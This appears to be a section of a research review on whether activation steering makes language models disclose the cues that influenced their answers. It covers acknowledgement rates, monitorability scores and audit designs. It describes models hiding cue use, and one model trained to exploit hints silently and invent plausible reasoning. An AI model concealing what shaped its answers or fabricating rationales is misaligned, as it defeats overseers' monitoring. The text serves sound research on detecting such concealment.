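In one of their own results, with the professor cue on GPQA, steering Gemma-3 12B added a mention to 22% of responses and removed one from 16%. Before steering, 45% of responses lacked a mention, so the recovery rate would be 22/45, or 49%, which is higher than 46%. Yet acknowledgement rose by just 6 percentage points, and the 90% confidence interval included zero. Steering had mostly changed which responses mentioned the cue. Occhipinti and colleagues' low collateral figure suggests that their vector did better, but the recovery rate alone couldn't have shown this.

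### One model out of three

Nguyen and colleagues steered three open-weight models: Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. They tested all four cues on questions from GPQA, but only the professor cue on questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

The researchers built the vectors in four ways. The contrastive vector is the standard difference of means between the model's own responses with and without an acknowledgement, as sorted by the judge. The synthetic vector uses template texts instead. The other two were trained by gradient descent, one to make the model more likely to write text that acknowledges the specific cue, and the other to make it more likely to write that it will consider the hints in the problem, without naming any cue. They added each unit vector at every generated token, with a coefficient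 of 5 for the main results.

Steering changed almost nothing in Gemma-3 4B. In Qwen-3.5 9B the effect on GPQA ranged from −4 to +6 points depending on the cue, and there was little effect elsewhere. It reliably increased acknowledgement only in Gemma-3 12B. These are the results there for the professor cue and the contrastive vector:

| Dataset | Gained a mention | Lost a mention | Net change | Hidden cue use |
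|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% → 5% |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% → 23% |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% → 37% |

The effect also varied by cue. On GPQA, the net change in Gemma-3 12B ranged from 1 point for the grading-code cue to 18 points for the unauthorised-access cue.

Where steering worked, the origin of the vector made little difference. All four constructions raised acknowledgement on MMLU by 24 to 28 points. A vector built for one cue worked about as well on another cue as that cue's own vector did. Across datasets, the effect of a transferred vector correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for the test dataset, but at only 0.22 with its own effect on the dataset it was built from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from BBH and MMLU increased acknowledgement on GPQA, although they did nothing useful on the datasets they were built from.

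The similarities between these vectors only partly support the idea that they all act on a general tendency in the model to disclose. In Gemma-3 12B, the contrastive and synthetic vectors for the professor cue on GPQA had a cosine similarity of 0.80, but the two optimised vectors were almost at right angles to both. The vector built from BBH was nearly at right angles to the one built from MMLU and still worked on MMLU. Vectors can therefore have similar effects without sharing a direction, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument would predict.

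Another possibility is that almost any disturbance of this model makes it mention the cue more. Vectors in unrelated directions had about the same effect, and so did coefficients of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. On MMLU the effect may have levelled off because acknowledgement was already close to 100%, but on GPQA it didn't grow with larger coefficients even though acknowledgement was well below 100%. A disturbance could increase mentions rather than reduce them if, for example, it led the model to restate the whole prompt before solving the problem. Nguyen and colleagues don't report results for random directions, which are a weak control for most purposes but would test this possibility.

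The choice of layer is a further weakness, as the researchers acknowledge. For each combination of model, dataset and cue, they steered at the layer where a probe best predicted acknowledgement. Each probe had more dimensions than training examples and separated its training data perfectly, so the choice of layer may depend heavily on chance. The layer also differed between datasets (layer 10 for MMLU, 3 for BBH and 15 for GPQA), so it is unclear how much of the difference in results between datasets is due to the layer.

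Probe accuracy didn't predict the steering effect across the GPQA cues either. The gap between detection and steering was starker in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), where a probe detected one kind of reasoning failure on medical questions with a balanced accuracy of 71.6%, but none of 29 steering configurations corrected it.

### What a rise in acknowledgement could mean

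The increase on MMLU has at least three possible causes. The model may be disclosing an influence that it previously left out, which is the intended effect. The vector may draw the model's attention to the cue, so that it relies on the cue more and has more influence to acknowledge. Or the model may mention the cue more often in general, even when the cue played no part in the answer.

On MMLU, cue use in Gemma-3 12B went from 32% to 35%, acknowledgement from 62% to 89%, and hidden cue use from 31% to 5%. Together, these rates imply roughly the following numbers for every 100 responses:

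| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Cued answer, cue mentioned | 22 | 33 |
| Cued answer, cue not mentioned | 10 | 2 |
| Another answer, cue mentioned | 40 | 56 |
| Another answer, cue not mentioned | 28 | 9 |

Greater reliance on the cue can't explain much of this, because the model gave only three more cued answers per 100 while mentions rose by about 27. Adding new, openly acknowledged cases can't alone explain the fall in the hidden share either. If the original 10 hidden cases had remained and the three extra cued answers had all been acknowledged, hidden cue use would be 10/35, or 29%, rather than 5%. The pooled results on GPQA are consistent with this. Across the four cues, acknowledgement in this model rose from 47% to 54% while cue use stayed at about 70%.

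These figures could miss a smaller increase in reliance, because they count cue use only when the answer changes. If steering raised the probability of the cued option from 5% to 30% on a question where the model still preferred another answer, measured cue use would stay the same. Recording the probabilities would show whether this happened. Accuracy on MMLU also fell by 7 points, more than three extra cued answers can account for, so the vector had some effect besides encouraging disclosure.

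The possibility that the vector makes the model mention the cue indiscriminately is much harder to rule out. A vector that made the model mention the cue in 90% of its responses, whatever role the cue played, would produce 90% acknowledgement and 10% hidden cue use without changing cue use. The actual results are close to this. In the table, 16 of the 27 additional mentions are in responses that didn't give the cued answer. The mention rate rose from 69% to 95% when the model gave the cued answer and from about 59% to 86% when it didn't, so the gap stayed at about 10 points.

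Some of those extra mentions may be honest. A model that writes "the professor favours C, but the calculation gives B" has considered the cue, rejected it and reported doing both. The judge is instructed to count any awareness of the cue, whether or not the model follows it, so this response gets the same score as one that says the professor's opinion decided the answer. Zaman and Srivastava gave their judge a stricter rule, which requires the text to make clear that the cue caused the model's answer. Applying that rule to the steered responses would separate the two cases.

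Some measures of monitorability penalise indiscriminate mention. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* uses one called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of influenced answers that the monitor flags) × (share of uninfluenced answers that it clears)

If a crude monitor flagged every mention of the cue, a model that always mentioned it would score zero, because the second factor would be zero. If we treat cue use as influence, the score with this monitor on the MMLU figures would fall from about 0.69 × 0.41 = 0.28 before steering to 0.95 × 0.14 = 0.13 after. By this standard, steering made monitoring harder. A monitor that checked whether the model accepted or rejected the cue would presumably do better.

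After steering, a response's failure to mention the cue was slightly better evidence that the cue hadn't influenced the answer. About a sixth of the responses that didn't mention the cue gave the cued answer, compared with about a quarter before steering. But there were only 160 test responses, so the figure of a sixth rests on about three cases.

On GPQA, the results for the professor cue were even less favourable. Out of every 100 responses, the number that gave the cued answer and mentioned the cue went from about 40 to 39, while the number that gave a different answer and mentioned the cue went from about 15 to 23. Nguyen and colleagues accept that these gains may come from responses that mention the cue without relying on it.

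### Testing with cues that have no effect

Prompting can also make models report cues, and all three effects can arise together when it does. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions containing misleading hints. With an ordinary prompt, the models acknowledged the hints in 20.7% of responses. When the prompt told them to look for hints and say whether they would follow them, the rate rose to 100%. But the rate at which they followed hints also rose, by 23.7 percentage points, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points. In 220 trials with no hint, they falsely reported one 68.2% of the time.

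That last figure is probably too high. Mehta detected acknowledgements by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a response that said "I notice no hints" would count as a false report. The same flaw may have inflated the 100%. Still, a steering study could easily include a condition without any hint.

It would catch only invented cues, though. To find out whether steering leads a model to credit cues that are present but irrelevant, an auditor needs cues that are known to have no effect. The test could go like this:

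1. Write pairs of cues that are similar in length, position and prominence, such as one that quotes a professor's opinion and one that quotes a coin toss.
2. Without steering, measure how each cue changes the probability of the cued option on each question. Keep the questions where one cue has a clear effect and the other has practically none.
3. Add the acknowledgement vector, and measure both effects again, in case steering has made the coin toss persuasive.
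4. Have a judge record whether each response says that the cue influenced the answer, since a passing mention of a coin toss is harmless.

Suppose steering raises claims of influence from 40% to 80% for the effective cues. If claims for the ineffective cues rise only from 5% to 10%, the vector promotes disclosure. If they rise from 5% to 45%, the vector has increased claims of influence by 40 percentage points whether or not the cue had an effect.

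The auditor also needs cases where a hidden influence is certain. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to exploit answer hints silently and invent plausible reasoning. It gets 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without, and it never mentions the hints. At least 60 of every 100 answers given with hints therefore depend on them, so a working acknowledgement vector should make the model mention the hint in many of those cases. If the vector failed to do so, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model trained to conceal a hint may be harder to steer than one that merely omits it.

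### A vector for faithful self-explanations

Bhan and colleagues targeted faithfulness in general, not just cue acknowledgement. They used the NeuroFaith scores described earlier to sort self-explanations into faithful and unfaithful groups. The difference between the groups' mean activations at the end of the explanation distinguished faithful from unfaithful explanations moderately well, with F1 scores between 61.1% and 74.5%.

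They then used such vectors to steer self-explanations of the two-hop questions. An explanation counts as faithful if the bridge object it names, such as the director Ingmar Bergman, also appears in the activations. For comparison, they subtracted existing vectors for hallucination and deceptiveness. The table gives the share of initially unfaithful explanations that became faithful.

| Model | Adding the faithfulness vector | Subtracting the hallucination vector | Subtracting the deceptiveness vector |
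|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 11.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 8.7% | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 11.0% | 9.2% | 3.9% |

These recovery rates are percentages of the unfaithful explanations, not of all explanations. If 40 of 100 explanations are unfaithful, converting 11% of them adds about four faithful ones, before subtracting any that changed from faithful to unfaithful.

The hallucination vector did nearly as well as the faithfulness vector. Steering against hallucination should make explanations more factually accurate, and an explanation that names the correct director is more likely to match the activations because they often contain the correct director. The faithfulness vector might work the same way, by making the model better at recalling facts while it explains.

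Cases where the model went wrong internally would show whether the faithfulness vector promotes faithfulness or correctness. Suppose the activations point to Akira Kurosawa when the director is really Bergman. A faithful explanation would repeat the mistake, so the vector promotes faithfulness if it makes the model name Kurosawa and correctness if it makes the model name Bergman. The result also needs to be checked by another method, because the same kind of score was used to select the texts for the vector and to judge the result.

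### Checking a steered confession

An acknowledgement vector can help an auditor even if it makes the model acknowledge influences too readily. Audits that steer a suspected factor require a list of factors to test, and explanations produced with the acknowledgement vector may mention factors that nobody had listed. The vector optimised without naming any cue is the most natural choice for this, though it has been tried only on questions that contained a planted cue. The auditor would still need evidence that each factor mentioned influenced the answer.

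Asking the model directly provides little of that evidence. In Mehta's study, models asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint said yes 99.4% of the time under the ordinary prompt. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation when the question was asked, so a model could have first noticed it then. A model can also notice a hint without following it.

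The timing of the steering also matters. Nguyen and colleagues steered throughout the response, so the vector affected the reasoning and the answer as well as the acknowledgement. The acknowledgement therefore describes, at best, what influenced the steered run. The original run may have reached the same answer for different reasons. With a self-explanation, an auditor can avoid this problem by letting the model answer without steering and adding the vector only while it explains.

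Suppose an open-weight model answers the bake sale question without mentioning the men's wealth, but with the vector added, its explanation says that wealth counted against one of them. The auditor should return to the unsteered model and test wealth like any other suspected factor, by weakening it while the model answers. If the odds between the two men shift clearly more than they do under control directions, the original explanation left out a real influence, and the steered explanation helped the auditor find it. If a thorough test finds no shift, the steered explanation's claim about wealth was probably false. If the steered explanation never mentions wealth, the auditor should test it anyway, since even the best result on MMLU left some cue use unacknowledged.
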